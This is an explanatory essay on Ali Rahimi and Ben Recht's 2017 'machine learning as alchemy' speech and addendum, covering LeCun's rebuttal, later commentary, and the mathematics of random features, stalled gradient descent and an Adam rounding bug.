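# Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht's 2017 blog posts on machine learning as alchemy

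## The award speech of 5 December 2017

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Benjamin Recht, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, published two posts about the state of machine learning on Recht's blog, argmin.net. "Reflections on Random Kitchen Sinks" (5 December 2017) is the text of a speech they wrote together and Rahimi delivered at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, called NeurIPS since 2018), a leading meeting of the field. The conference ran from 4 to 9 December in Long Beach, California (Berkeley Lab, 2017). The speech drew attention because Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy, a craft whose methods give practical results although nobody understands why they work. "An Addendum to Alchemy" (11 December 2017) explains what he and Recht had meant.

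Rahimi gave the speech while accepting the conference's Test of Time award, which goes to a paper from about a decade earlier that has kept its importance. NeurIPS lists the 2017 winner as *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, which Rahimi and Recht had presented at the 2007 meeting. In the first half of the speech, Rahimi describes how that paper came about and what was wrong with it. This history matters for the rest of the speech because he and Recht use it as their example of how research ought to go.

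### Learning from examples

A machine learning program starts from examples, each a pair of an input $x$ (such as the answers on a census form or the pixels of a photograph) and the correct output $y$. Training is the search for a function $f$ that turns the inputs into the outputs. A loss function measures each mistake, for example as the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $y$, and training adjusts the parameters of $f$, the numbers in it that can be changed, until the average loss is small. A function can do well on the training examples and badly on others, so researchers hold some examples back and measure the error on those, called the test error. A benchmark is a shared task and dataset on which researchers rank their methods, usually by test error.

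Gradient descent is the common way to adjust the parameters. It computes the direction in which changing the parameters lowers the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple operations with a large number of parameters, learn this way. Deep learning means working with neural networks that have many layers.

Kernel machines were the main rival to neural networks when Rahimi and Recht began. A kernel $k(x,y)$ is a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2)$, equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. To predict the output for a new input, the machine compares it with every one of the $N$ training examples and adds up the results:

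$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,k(x,x_i).$$

Only the weights $c_i$ come from training. The support vector machine, or SVM, is the best-known method of this kind.

Training on large datasets takes a lot of time and memory because it needs the similarity of every example to every other, a table of $N^2$ numbers for $N$ examples. With half a million examples, the table has 250 billion entries and takes up about two terabytes at eight bytes each. *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, a survey of the later literature by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), puts the training time of one standard kernel method on the order of $N^3$. Rahimi and Recht remarked in 2007 that training an SVM on half a million examples could take days on a powerful workstation.

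### Random features

Rahimi and Recht say in the speech that the idea goes back to the 2006 NIPS meeting. Deep learning had just begun to match simple linear methods, and people in the hallway wondered how it would compare with kernel machines. Nobody had an easy way to train a kernel machine on a large dataset, so Rahimi and Recht set out to develop one.

Their method replaces the kernel with an average of random waves. Draw a vector $w$ from a Gaussian distribution, so that each coordinate is an independent bell-curve number, and draw a shift $b$ evenly between 0 and $2\pi$. The function $\sqrt2\cos(w\cdot x+b)$ is then a wave across the space of inputs; $w$ fixes its direction and frequency, and $b$ its starting point. Take the value of this wave at two inputs and multiply:

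$$2\cos(w\cdot x+b)\cos(w\cdot y+b)=\cos(w\cdot(x-y))+\cos(w\cdot(x+y)+2b).$$

Averaging over all shifts $b$ makes the last term vanish. Averaging what remains over the Gaussian draws of $w$ gives exactly the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2)$. By Bochner's theorem, a classical result of harmonic analysis, the same trick works for every continuous and properly scaled kernel that depends only on $x-y$, with each kernel having its own distribution of $w$.

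A computer cannot average over infinitely many waves, so it draws $D$ of them and sets

$$z_j(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad k(x,y)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{D}z_j(x)\,z_j(y).$$

The functions $z_j$ are the random features. Put this approximation into the kernel machine's formula and change the order of the two sums:

$$f(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\sum_{j=1}^{D}z_j(x_i)z_j(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,z_j(x_i)\Big)z_j(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\alpha_j\,z_j(x).$$

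The bracket does not involve the new input $x$, so for each wave it is a number, $\alpha_j$. This replaces the $N$ weights, one per example, with $D$ weights, one per wave. One can fit the $\alpha_j$ directly, without first finding the $c_i$, by computing the features of every example and running ordinary linear regression. The training examples are then no longer needed. For half a million examples and 500 features, the table shrinks from two terabytes to two gigabytes.

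The approximate kernel is an average of $D$ independent draws, one for each wave. In the Gaussian case each draw has a variance of at most 1, so the typical error is at most $1/\sqrt D$. Halving the error takes four times as many waves, and an error of 0.01, or 1% of the kernel's largest value, takes about 10,000, which is the figure in the speech. The 2007 paper also contains stricter guarantees. For one fixed pair of inputs, and for a variant that uses a cosine and a sine per frequency, the chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-D\varepsilon^2/2)$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ for all pairs of inputs at once, $D$ must grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions over $\varepsilon^2$, times a logarithm.

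### An odd result and its explanation

Yet in the experiments a few hundred features were often enough. Rahimi and Recht compared linear regression on random cosines (with a small penalty on large weights, which makes it "ridge regression") with standard programs for exact kernel machines. Four of their five datasets gave these test errors:

| Dataset | Training examples | $D$ | Random cosines | Exact kernel machine |
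|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6% | 11% |
| Census | 18,000 | 500 | 5% | 9% |
| Adult | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Forest Cover | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6% | 2.2% |

With 300 features, the kernel values can easily be off by 5%, yet the predictor built on them beat the kernel machine it was meant to approximate. On the Adult dataset, it did so after 9 seconds of training, compared with 7 minutes for the kernel machine. In the speech, Rahimi called this part of the story shady. A loose error bound can't explain the result, because the error of an average over $D$ features shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt D$.

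The results in the table are somewhat less clear-cut than the anecdote. The exact machines were SVMs, which use a different loss from ridge regression, so part of the gap on the first two datasets may come from the loss rather than the random features. The lead on Adult is only 0.2 percentage points. On Forest Cover, 5,000 cosines did far worse than the exact machine, though a second kind of random feature in the same paper, which cuts the input space into randomly placed grids, reached 2.2% error in 25 minutes, where the exact SVM had taken 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht's interpretation was that smooth waves suit tasks where the answer varies gradually between examples and fail where the machine has to memorize many of them. They warned that on the fifth dataset, a set of network intrusion records, training on 50 of the nearly five million examples already gave an error of about 8%, so it is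 a poor test of any method.

Rahimi and Recht submitted the paper with the gap in it. In the speech, they credit the conference's "rigor police", the people who asked hard questions, with making them go back and close it.

The explanation took two more papers, both from 2008, *Uniform Approximation of Functions with Random Bases* and *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*. The second, which gave the speech its title, dropped the kernel from the explanation altogether. Recht's lecture that April (Recht 2008, *Approximation Theory*) presents the idea between the two stages. A small neural network is a weighted sum of simple functions, each with inner parameters of its own. Tuning those inner parameters is hard, but once they are fixed, finding the weights is nearly always trivial. Recht considered picking the inner parameters at random and optimizing only the weights. He concluded that, given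 some prior knowledge of which frequencies the target function contains, this does about as well as the classical results for carefully chosen functions.

So the random functions are a basis, a stock of building blocks from which one can assemble other functions, in the way that a Fourier series assembles a signal from sines and cosines. The argument is short. Suppose that the best predictor is some mixture of the building blocks $\phi(x;w)$,

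$$f^*(x)=\int\alpha(w)\,\phi(x;w)\,dw,\qquad |\alpha(w)|\le C\,p(w),$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which one draws $w$. The condition on the right rules out a target that leans heavily on blocks one would hardly ever draw. Now draw $K$ blocks and give the $k$-th the weight $\alpha(w_k)/(K\,p(w_k))$. The sum is an average of $K$ random functions whose mean is exactly $f^*$, so its distance from $f^*$ is of the order $C/\sqrt K$. Nobody knows these weights in practice, but the proof only needs them to exist, because training searches over all weights within the permitted range. With $m$ training examples, the test loss of the trained predictor then exceeds the best possible in this class by an amount of the order

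$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

None of this involves a kernel, so the old puzzle no longer arises. Three hundred cosines approximate the Gaussian kernel poorly, but they only need to contain one good predictor for the data at hand, and that predictor may outperform the kernel machine's.

The bound does not explain why so few features worked. It still falls only as $1/\sqrt K$, and balancing its two terms would take as many features as there are examples, or 32,000 for Adult, where 500 had been enough. Eight years later, Rudi and Rosasco (2016) gave a sharper bound in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*. They proved for ridge regression that about $\sqrt n\log n$ features suffice for an error bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples. For Adult that is about 1,900, up to a constant, which is much closer to 500. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat the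 number of features needed to approximate a kernel and the number needed to predict well as separate questions. They describe why good performance on one does not carry over to the other as an open problem, which they answer in part.

In the kitchen sinks paper, Rahimi and Recht also tested the idea with decision stumps instead of cosines. A decision stump is a rule that only checks whether one chosen measurement lies above a threshold. Adaboost, the established method, carefully picks its stumps one after another, while Rahimi and Recht drew theirs at random and fitted the weights. They needed more stumps for the same accuracy, but *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* reports nearly the same test error on three datasets in a tenth to a thousandth of the time. The method is simple enough for a classroom demonstration. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Random Feature Machines, a.k.a. Random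 Kitchen Sinks* (2021), 30 random cosines separate 200 points into their two classes without a mistake, though these are the same points used for the fitting.

Random building blocks were not new in 2007. The kitchen sinks paper traces them to the earliest neural networks, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the reading list *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), points to a 1994 article by Yoh-Han Pao and two co-authors with a highly similar and perhaps identical idea. Rahimi and Recht contributed the link to kernels and the explanation of why the method works. The explanation matters more for the speech. Their method performed better than their theory allowed, and under pressure from colleagues they found out why. This is what they mean by rigor, and they go on to complain that the field had stopped working this way.

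### The alchemy comparison

Rahimi and Recht began their complaint by praising the field's progress since 2007. They said that researchers had come to share their code and compare methods on common benchmarks, that results had become easier to reproduce, and that whole companies had been built on the technology. But the field's self-congratulation bothered them. People in the field liked to call machine learning "the new electricity", and Rahimi and Recht proposed alchemy as the better comparison.

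Rahimi and Recht add that alchemy worked, crediting alchemists with metallurgy, textile dyes, glass-making and medicines. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, similarly uses "alchemy" to mean tricks that work well in practice but are very poorly understood. It compares this to the state of cryptography before Claude Shannon and before the invention of public keys. The charge is therefore milder than it sounds, since nobody was accusing the field of fraud or a lack of results.

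Rahimi then says that the same alchemists believed that leeches cured diseases and that base metal could turn into gold, and that scientists had to dismantle two thousand years of alchemical theory before modern physics and chemistry could arise. This history is rough, since leeches belonged to ordinary medicine at least as much as to alchemy, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The alchemists' success in making good glass was not evidence for their theory that base metal could become gold. Someone who has only recipes, and no tested account of why they work, can't tell which of the accompanying beliefs are true or where the next recipe will fail.

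Rahimi and Recht say alchemy is fine for a photo-sharing service, but by 2017 the uses of machine learning had changed. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) quotes Rahimi as telling the hall, "We are building systems that govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue." He also mentioned elections. He wanted to live in a society whose systems rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

This step of the argument has the least support. Rahimi and Recht name no medical system or social network that did harm because its makers could not explain it. Their examples come from the daily work of training neural networks: gradient descent that stalls on a small problem, a change in rounding that disrupts someone's results, and batch normalization, a popular technique without an agreed explanation. These examples bear on whether researchers understand their tools. In the speech, they do not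 discuss whether a hospital needs that understanding or could make do with thorough testing.

### Two requests

The speech ends with two requests to colleagues, one of which concerns the choice of experiments. Rahimi asked the audience to think of all the experiments they had run in the past year to crack a dataset or to see whether a technique would improve results, and then of those they had run to explain a puzzling effect. He and Recht thought the field ran plenty of experiments to raise scores and far too few to explain results. They asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, each small enough to settle one point, which could together lead to an understanding of large systems.

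The other request, which received much less notice, is for better tools. The mature tools for training at very large scale were nearly all variants of gradient descent. Rahimi and Recht wanted tools that worked at a comparable scale for solving linear systems, which means finding the unknowns in many linear equations at once, and for matrix factorization, which means writing a large table of numbers as a product of simpler ones. Linear solvers are attractive for their own method because, once the random waves are in place and the loss is the squared error, training only requires solving one linear system with $D$ unknowns, and the solution doesn't depend on a step size or starting point. The short program at the end of Recht's 2008 lecture draws the waves, computes the cosines, and solves the linear equations with a standard solver.

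## What the authors said they meant by rigor

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had pioneered neural networks for images, posted a rebuttal to the speech on Facebook within a day, on 6 December 2017. Rahimi answered about six hours later, according to Synced. He signed that answer alone, and it is separate from *An Addendum to Alchemy*, which he and Recht published on 11 December. They name no critic in the addendum and present it as a clarification after a great deal of feedback.

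### LeCun's objection

LeCun understood the speech as a complaint about missing theory. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he calls the alchemy comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agrees that understanding is good, but says that inventing new methods and "new tricks" is also a goal, and that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the airplane preceded aerodynamics. LeCun's explanation is that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take on a complicated one only when it has practical importance. If so, we should expect a period in which deep learning works and nobody can explain it.

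LeCun then argues that the demand for theory is dangerous because it has done damage before. Some models have a convex loss, shaped like a bowl, so gradient descent with a suitable step size moves toward the lowest value. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and nobody could guarantee that training would end in a good one. LeCun says networks worked in practice anyway, but the field dropped them for more than ten years in favor of methods with proofs. He calls some of these methods "glorified template matching", which fits kernel machines, since they compare each new input with stored examples. He also mentions "1957-style random feature methods", a dig at the prize-winning paper itself. (The perceptron, an early neural network with randomly wired connections, dates from 1957.) He compares choosing a method because one can prove things about it to looking for lost car keys under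 a street light when they were dropped somewhere else.

LeCun argues that people who want more understanding should produce it. He compares the speech to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine in the eighteenth century, for not being Sadi Carnot, who began its theory in the nineteenth. LeCun was working toward more understanding himself, by helping to organize a workshop on deep learning at IPAM, a mathematics institute, for the following February.

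The list of inventions does little to weaken the speech, because Rahimi had already credited the alchemists with glass and dyes. The lost decade is a more serious argument, because asking for too much rigor can hold back research. But the computers and data of the time may also have contributed to the delay. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, considers better hardware and large datasets crucial to the later success of neural networks.

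Watt is also an awkward example for LeCun. He had no theory of thermodynamics, but he ran simple experiments to explain a puzzling effect, which is what Rahimi had asked of his audience. While repairing a model steam engine in Glasgow in the 1760s, Watt noticed that it used a surprising amount of steam. He took measurements and found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which the engine cooled on every stroke. That finding led him to the separate condenser, his most important improvement.

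### Rahimi's reply to LeCun

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepts the advice to fix the problem and says that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt had given him the same advice a year earlier. He says he had found it hard to make progress with a small group and was overwhelmed by the scale of the task, so his talk was a plea for help.

Rahimi thinks the problem is one of pedagogy rather than theory, and writes that "Math for math's sake won't help." He suggests that LeCun is good at building deep networks because he has run more experiments than almost anyone. Newcomers lack that experience and hear only about entire models that work, so the craft looks like magic. If a paper reports a record score for a network with fifty layers, a new way of rescaling their outputs and a special schedule of step sizes, a newcomer can copy the network but can't tell which of these choices matters.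 Testing one of them on a two-layer network would be less impressive but would teach more.

He also defends alchemical work, saying it speeds researchers up and fixes immediate problems. He has "the deepest respect" for people who can build working systems on intuition, and he wants them to give everyone else "pedagogical nuggets," which he equates with the simple experiments and simple theorems of the speech.

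In the speech, Rahimi wanted rigor because machine learning had begun to affect healthcare and elections. In the reply, he wants it because it would make more researchers productive, and he doesn't mention healthcare or elections. He also writes as though experts already have the knowledge and only need to pass it on. But an expert's intuition may be wrong, as the alchemists' often was. Simple experiments are useful then too, because they can reveal the mistake.

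LeCun agreed about pedagogy but doubted that the theorems would come. In his second answer, which Synced quotes, he welcomes simple and general theorems but warns that there may be no simple ones for neural networks. He compares this to the lack of an exact general formula for solving the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, or the three-body problem, which asks how three objects move under each other's gravity. Neural networks may likewise follow rules that are easy to write down but behave in ways that no short formula can describe.

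The comparison is a much stronger objection to simple theorems than to simple experiments. In 1883 the engineer Osborne Reynolds sent a thread of dye through water in a glass pipe to see when smooth flow becomes turbulent. Without having to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, he found that this depends on a single number, which combines the speed of the flow, the width of the pipe and the viscosity of the fluid.

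### The clarifications in the addendum

Rahimi and Recht write in the addendum that "the most important part of rigor is better empiricism, not more mathematical theories." They complain that empiricism has come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something works. They want researchers to work like experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to explain complex systems.

A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Suppose a team adds a new kind of layer to a network, spends a month tuning the step size, and gains a point on a benchmark. The gain may come from the layer or from the tuning. To find out, the team would train the network with and without the layer, tune both versions the same amount, and repeat each run from several random starting points. To learn why the layer helps, they would also need an explanation that predicts something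 besides the score, for example that the benefit should vanish in shallow networks, and they would need to test that prediction.

Abel (2017), who attended the conference, gives similar examples in the report *NeurIPS 2017* for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Abel would like researchers to ask not only which algorithm collected the most reward, but also how well it explored its surroundings, how often it settled on a very bad strategy, and where and why it failed. Abel took the speech as a call for more rigor in experiments, methods and evaluation, "and not necessarily just more theory". This is weak evidence of how listeners understood the speech at the time, because the addendum may have influenced Abel, who wrote on the day it appeared and recommends it to readers.

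Rahimi and Recht deny that they want the field to slow down. They ask for "more effort in justification, not less invention", and they call "because it worked" a justification of last resort. They do not say where the extra effort should come from, although explaining old methods takes time away from inventing new ones. If reviewers insisted on explanations, they would also reject some useful inventions, which is the danger LeCun had in mind. In the addendum, Rahimi and Recht respond only with an assurance that invention need not suffer.

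Rahimi and Recht also write that they meant alchemy "not as a pejorative" but as a name for a methodology that produces practical results. This is only partly convincing. Synced reports that Rahimi had told the audience he wanted society's systems to rest on rigorous knowledge "and not on alchemy", which is plainly a criticism. Nguyen observes that medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete theories and that nobody calls them alchemy. He thinks deep learning is different because researchers often can't tell whether a behavior comes from single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data, and because networks learn features that people can't easily interpret. If he is right, better research habits would not remove the part of the difficulty that comes from the networks themselves.

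In the speech, "rigor police" referred to the people who asked hard questions at the conference's poster sessions, where researchers explain their papers to whoever comes by. Rahimi and Recht later called the phrase a metaphor for "an inner voice that holds our arguments to a higher standard." They said they had named the learning theorists Nati Srebro, Shai Ben-David, Ofer Dekel and Manfred Warmuth because they judge their own reasoning by whether they would be willing to present it to one of the four. They wanted each researcher to ask whether an explanation gets to the bottom of the matter or only provides an intuition, and did not want "vigilante theorists" policing the field.

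Their own history fits the original meaning better, since they closed the gap in the 2007 paper only because other people asked questions. Anyone who wants more rigor because of that story has a reason to want tougher reviewers and audiences as well as researchers who are stricter with themselves.

Rahimi and Recht end the addendum, after some corrections to the speech's technical examples, by noting a "complementary" surge of work in ethics, fairness, interpretability and safety, which they consider equally important. They thus treat these subjects as separate from rigor. Interpretability is an odd one to separate, since it tries to make a model's workings understandable to people, which is close to what they were asking for.

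Some later writers include more in rigor. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue that it covers many concerns of responsible AI, the study of how AI affects people and society. One of their examples is research that tries to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The statistics in such a study may be faultless, but it rests on the discredited idea that a face reveals character, which Olteanu and colleagues regard as a failure of rigor as well as of ethics. Nguyen makes a related point about alignment, the design of AI systems that act on the values of their designers or benefit humanity. He argues that good benchmark scores can't establish alignment, because that requires knowing whether a system will keep to its intended goals in conditions absent from its training. On this view, safety depends on the kind of explanation that Rahimi and Recht wanted.

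### Did the speech stress experiments over theory?

To support their account of rigor, Rahimi and Recht write in the addendum that the word "experiments" is central to the talk and appears several times, while "theorem" and "theory" barely appear. This matches the published text, which has "experiments" four times, mostly in the closing request to colleagues, and "theorems" once, in the phrase "simple theorems". LeCun summarized the speech as a complaint about theory and left out that request, which is the most direct statement of what Rahimi wanted people to do.

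Still, a word count is a poor guide to how a speech comes across. The first half is about a mathematical bound that failed to explain a good result, and Rahimi and Recht closed the gap with a proof, so their main example of rigor is theory. The critics they remember fondly were theorists, and Rahimi says he misses them and wishes they would come back. He was accepting an award for a kernel method from the period when, as LeCun remembers it, the field shunned neural networks for lack of proofs. He was nervous in the hall and left out a sentence praising batch normalization. A listener who had worked on neural networks through those years could easily hear a wish to return to the old order. LeCun did, and he wrote that the "Good Old NIPS world" had not been a better place.

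He went further than the speech allows. Rahimi never proposes that researchers should use only methods they can prove things about. The addendum corrects a misunderstanding that the speech had invited, but it also changes the emphasis. The speech on 5 December presented experiments alongside theory, while the addendum six days later clearly put experiments first.

### Huszár and Barak on the exchange

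The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár defended the speech on 7 December, four days before the addendum. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), he writes that LeCun raises good points about engineering but ends up arguing against things Rahimi hadn't said. He thinks the speech was provocative but not wrong, though he disagrees with a few points. He takes rigor to mean thoroughness, which need not involve theorems. A thorough researcher admits a method's likely weaknesses, designs experiments that expose them, and predicts how an algorithm will behave on a toy problem before testing it. This is very close to the meaning given in the addendum, so a reader could find it in the speech before the authors explained it.

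Huszár argues that the field now unfairly dismisses ideas for lacking record scores, much as LeCun says it once dismissed neural networks for lacking proofs. His example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The images in the original GAN paper were very good for their time, but he believes that by 2017 the same paper would have been unpublishable because its images no longer looked pretty enough.

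He accepts methods without a theory but not careless evaluation. Getting a new deep learning idea to work takes many attempts, and researchers tend to report the best one. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in any one trial, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 independent trials is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A single reported success is therefore weak evidence unless readers know how many failures came before it.

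Huszár had also seen people offer "because it worked" as their first justification for a method. He had found a theoretical problem in scheduled sampling, which trains networks to produce sequences, such as sentences, by feeding them some of their own predictions. People replied that the method had won a benchmark competition and so must be correct. Huszár answers that it is still a problem if a method works for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave, because their explanation will mislead anyone who relies on it to improve the method or use it elsewhere.

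Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, responded to LeCun's joke about the car keys in February 2018 on the blog Windows on Theory. He grants that LeCun is in a sense "very right" and cites the mathematician Jack Edmonds, who helped found the theory of efficient algorithms. In the paper that defined his standard of efficiency, Edmonds warned against letting any rigid criterion hold back practical algorithms. But Barak points out that the goal in LeCun's joke is a practical one, finding the keys. Someone who wants to understand the terrain does well to start where the light is best and then put up new lights. This answers LeCun's charge against simple theorems, provided that the simple cases resemble the complex ones. A result about a two-layer network helps with a large one only if the same effect occurs in both, which researchers have to check case by case.

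### What they still disagreed about

Synced quotes Yiran Chen of Duke University as saying that LeCun had overreacted and that the two positions did not really conflict. The broad principles did not conflict, since Rahimi and LeCun both valued understanding and invention, and neither wanted to ban methods that lack a theory.

Rahimi and LeCun did not settle how much general theory would help in practice. LeCun returned to the question in February 2019 at the Institute for Advanced Study workshop "Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?". In his abstract he repeats that artifacts come before theory and calls empiricism a legitimate method, "albeit an inefficient one". He wants an equivalent of thermodynamics for learning and expects a theoretical underpinning to speed up progress greatly, but warns that general theories have limited practical implications. He had moved some way towards Rahimi,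 who had told him that alchemical work speeds the field up. But the empiricism LeCun defends includes trying things to see what works, while Rahimi and Recht had asked for experiments that test an explanation.

LeCun and Rahimi also disagreed about who should explain existing methods. LeCun thought the people unhappy with the state of the field should do it. Rahimi wanted the most skilled builders to take part, because they had intuitions everyone else lacked. Those builders had little to gain from it if Huszár is right that the field celebrates new methods and does too little to reward people who explain existing ones.

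## The speech's technical examples and their corrections

Rahimi introduced his technical examples by asking who in the audience had built a deep network from scratch, watched it fail and blamed themselves. He suggested that gradient descent was at fault instead. The addendum corrects several of the examples and adds a claim about how models come to suit the methods used to train them.

### The linear network that stalls

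The speech's main example is about the simplest deep network there is. It has two layers with nothing between them, so it multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W_2$ and then by a matrix $W_1$. The correct output is $Ax$ for some fixed matrix $A$, and training has to find two matrices whose product is $A$. The accompanying notebook, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum in a Two Layer Linear Net*, gives the loss as

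$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W_1W_2x-Ax\|^2=\|W_1W_2-A\|_F^2,$$

where the coordinates of $x$ are independent bell-curve numbers and the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of $W_1W_2-A$. A perfect answer exists, with a loss of zero.

Training is difficult because $A$ is badly conditioned. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches different directions, and its condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest. In the speech, this ratio was $10^{20}$. The loss fell quickly and then almost stopped falling. Rahimi said that training had not reached a local minimum, because the gradients were not shrinking to zero. He said a lack of data was not the cause either, because the same thing happened when he minimized the exact expected loss, which doesn't depend on a sample.

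The notebook compares gradient descent with a version of the Levenberg-Marquardt method. At each step, this method approximates the network's output as a linear function of the weights, solves a least-squares problem for the change that would remove the remaining error, and makes 5% or 20% of that change. Where the approximation is good, a 20% step removes a fifth of the error in every direction, weak or strong, so a bad condition number does little harm. But the method has to solve for all the weights at once, which is easy with the notebook's 96 weights but infeasible, in this direct form, with billions. That is why Rahimi asked in the speech for linear solvers that work at scale.

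A colleague told Rahimi and Recht that a condition number of $10^{20}$ seemed high. They report in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that $10^5$ gives similar behavior, and offer the notebook as a demonstration. The notebook is weaker evidence than it appears. Its code makes $A$ by multiplying ten rows of random numbers by scales spaced evenly between 1 and the chosen "condition number". Nine of those scales are within a factor of about ten of each other, and $A$ has only six columns, so its true condition number is probably in the tens. The notebook also tries only four step sizes for gradient descent, each ten times the last, and stops after 3,000 steps, so gradient descent might have made much more progress with better tuning. It also measures the two methods differently, summing the squared errors for gradient descent but squaring the sum of the errors for Levenberg-Marquardt.

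The claim about $10^5$ is nevertheless right, as a version with single numbers shows. Let the network be $w_1w_2$, the target $s$, and the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-s)^2$. If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, and a step of size $\eta$ changes their product $p$ to

$$p\,\bigl(1+\eta(s-p)\bigr)^2.$$

While $p$ is far below $s$, each step multiplies it by only about $1+2\eta s$, so the smaller the target, the slower the growth. For small steps, the product reaches half the target after roughly

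$$\frac{1}{2\eta s}\,\ln\frac{s-p_0}{p_0}$$

steps, where $p_0$ is its starting value. With $\eta=0.1$ and $p_0=10^{-8}$, that makes about 92 steps for $s=1$ and about 3.5 million for $s=10^{-5}$. (Computing the steps one at a time gives 97 for $s=1$.) A matrix with singular values 1 and $10^{-5}$ behaves like these two problems side by side, as long as the weights start out aligned with its directions. A bigger step saves at most a factor of ten or so, because a step size above 1 makes the larger part unstable. Grosse (2021), in *A Toy Model*, a lecture on linear regression, derives the same kind of limit for any bowl-shaped loss: the steepest direction caps the step size, and the flattest one then sets the pace.

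Once training has fitted the larger part, the missing smaller part adds only about $10^{-10}$ to the squared error. That is accurate enough to predict $y$ to within 1%, but not to recover $x$ from $y$, because running the map backwards magnifies whatever lies in the weak direction by 100,000. At the original condition number of $10^{20}$, the smallest part would have added about $10^{-40}$. Added to 1, that is too small to make a difference in ordinary computer arithmetic, so any stall the audience saw must have had another cause.

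An independent rerun on GitHub, *The failure of gradient descent*, uses 600 data points and makes $A$ badly conditioned by enlarging one singular value. With a condition number of 3 or 4, gradient descent settled in about 20 passes through the data, though at a higher loss than Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss. Enlarging the singular value required smaller and smaller steps and slowed training.

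*Gradient descent with identity initialization* (2018) later analyzed deep linear networks in which every layer starts as the identity matrix. If the target matrix is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, the number of updates needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the condition number. If it is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue, training never reaches it. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* guarantees steady convergence, but only if the starting loss is lower than that of any solution that ignores a direction altogether. In the example above, ignoring the weak direction adds only $10^{-10}$ to the loss, so the starting loss would have to be about as low as the loss at which training stalls. Depth can also help. According to *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018), extra linear layers rescale the steps in favor of directions in which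 training has already moved, and this sped up training on some regression problems.

Rahimi anticipated the complaint that the example was contrived, and replied that researchers build knowledge by trying their tools on simple cases and working up to harder ones. The example suits that purpose well because a few lines of algebra explain the stall, but it doesn't establish that ill-conditioning is what causes trouble in large networks.

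### Boris's rounding error and the TensorFlow reports

Rahimi also described an email from a friend named Boris, whose training broke after another team changed the default rounding in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. TensorFlow had been cutting off surplus digits, and the change made it round to the nearest value instead. Rahimi took the failure as a sign that gradient descent was brittle.

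A colleague then found the cause, which the addendum reports. Boris was using Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them before changing the weight $w$:

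$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}.$$

The usual value of $\beta_2$ is 0.999, which the new rounding turned into 1. Then $v_t$ stays at zero, $1-\beta_2^t$ is also zero, and the correction divides zero by zero. The addendum does not name the number format, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format designed for machine learning, would behave this way. Its largest value below 1 is about 0.996. Cutting off digits therefore turns 0.999 into 0.996, a usable setting, while rounding to the nearest value gives 1.

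This would happen on any loss, however well-behaved, so the incident is not evidence about gradient descent. Rahimi and Recht reclassified it as "a software bug, not an algorithmic bug". The choice of $\beta_2$ still matters within the valid range. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Tuning Adam(W)*, tested $\beta_2$ values on several language and vision tasks and found that values as close to 1 as the default cause sudden spikes in the loss. For medium and large batches, a much smaller value often gave better results on new data.

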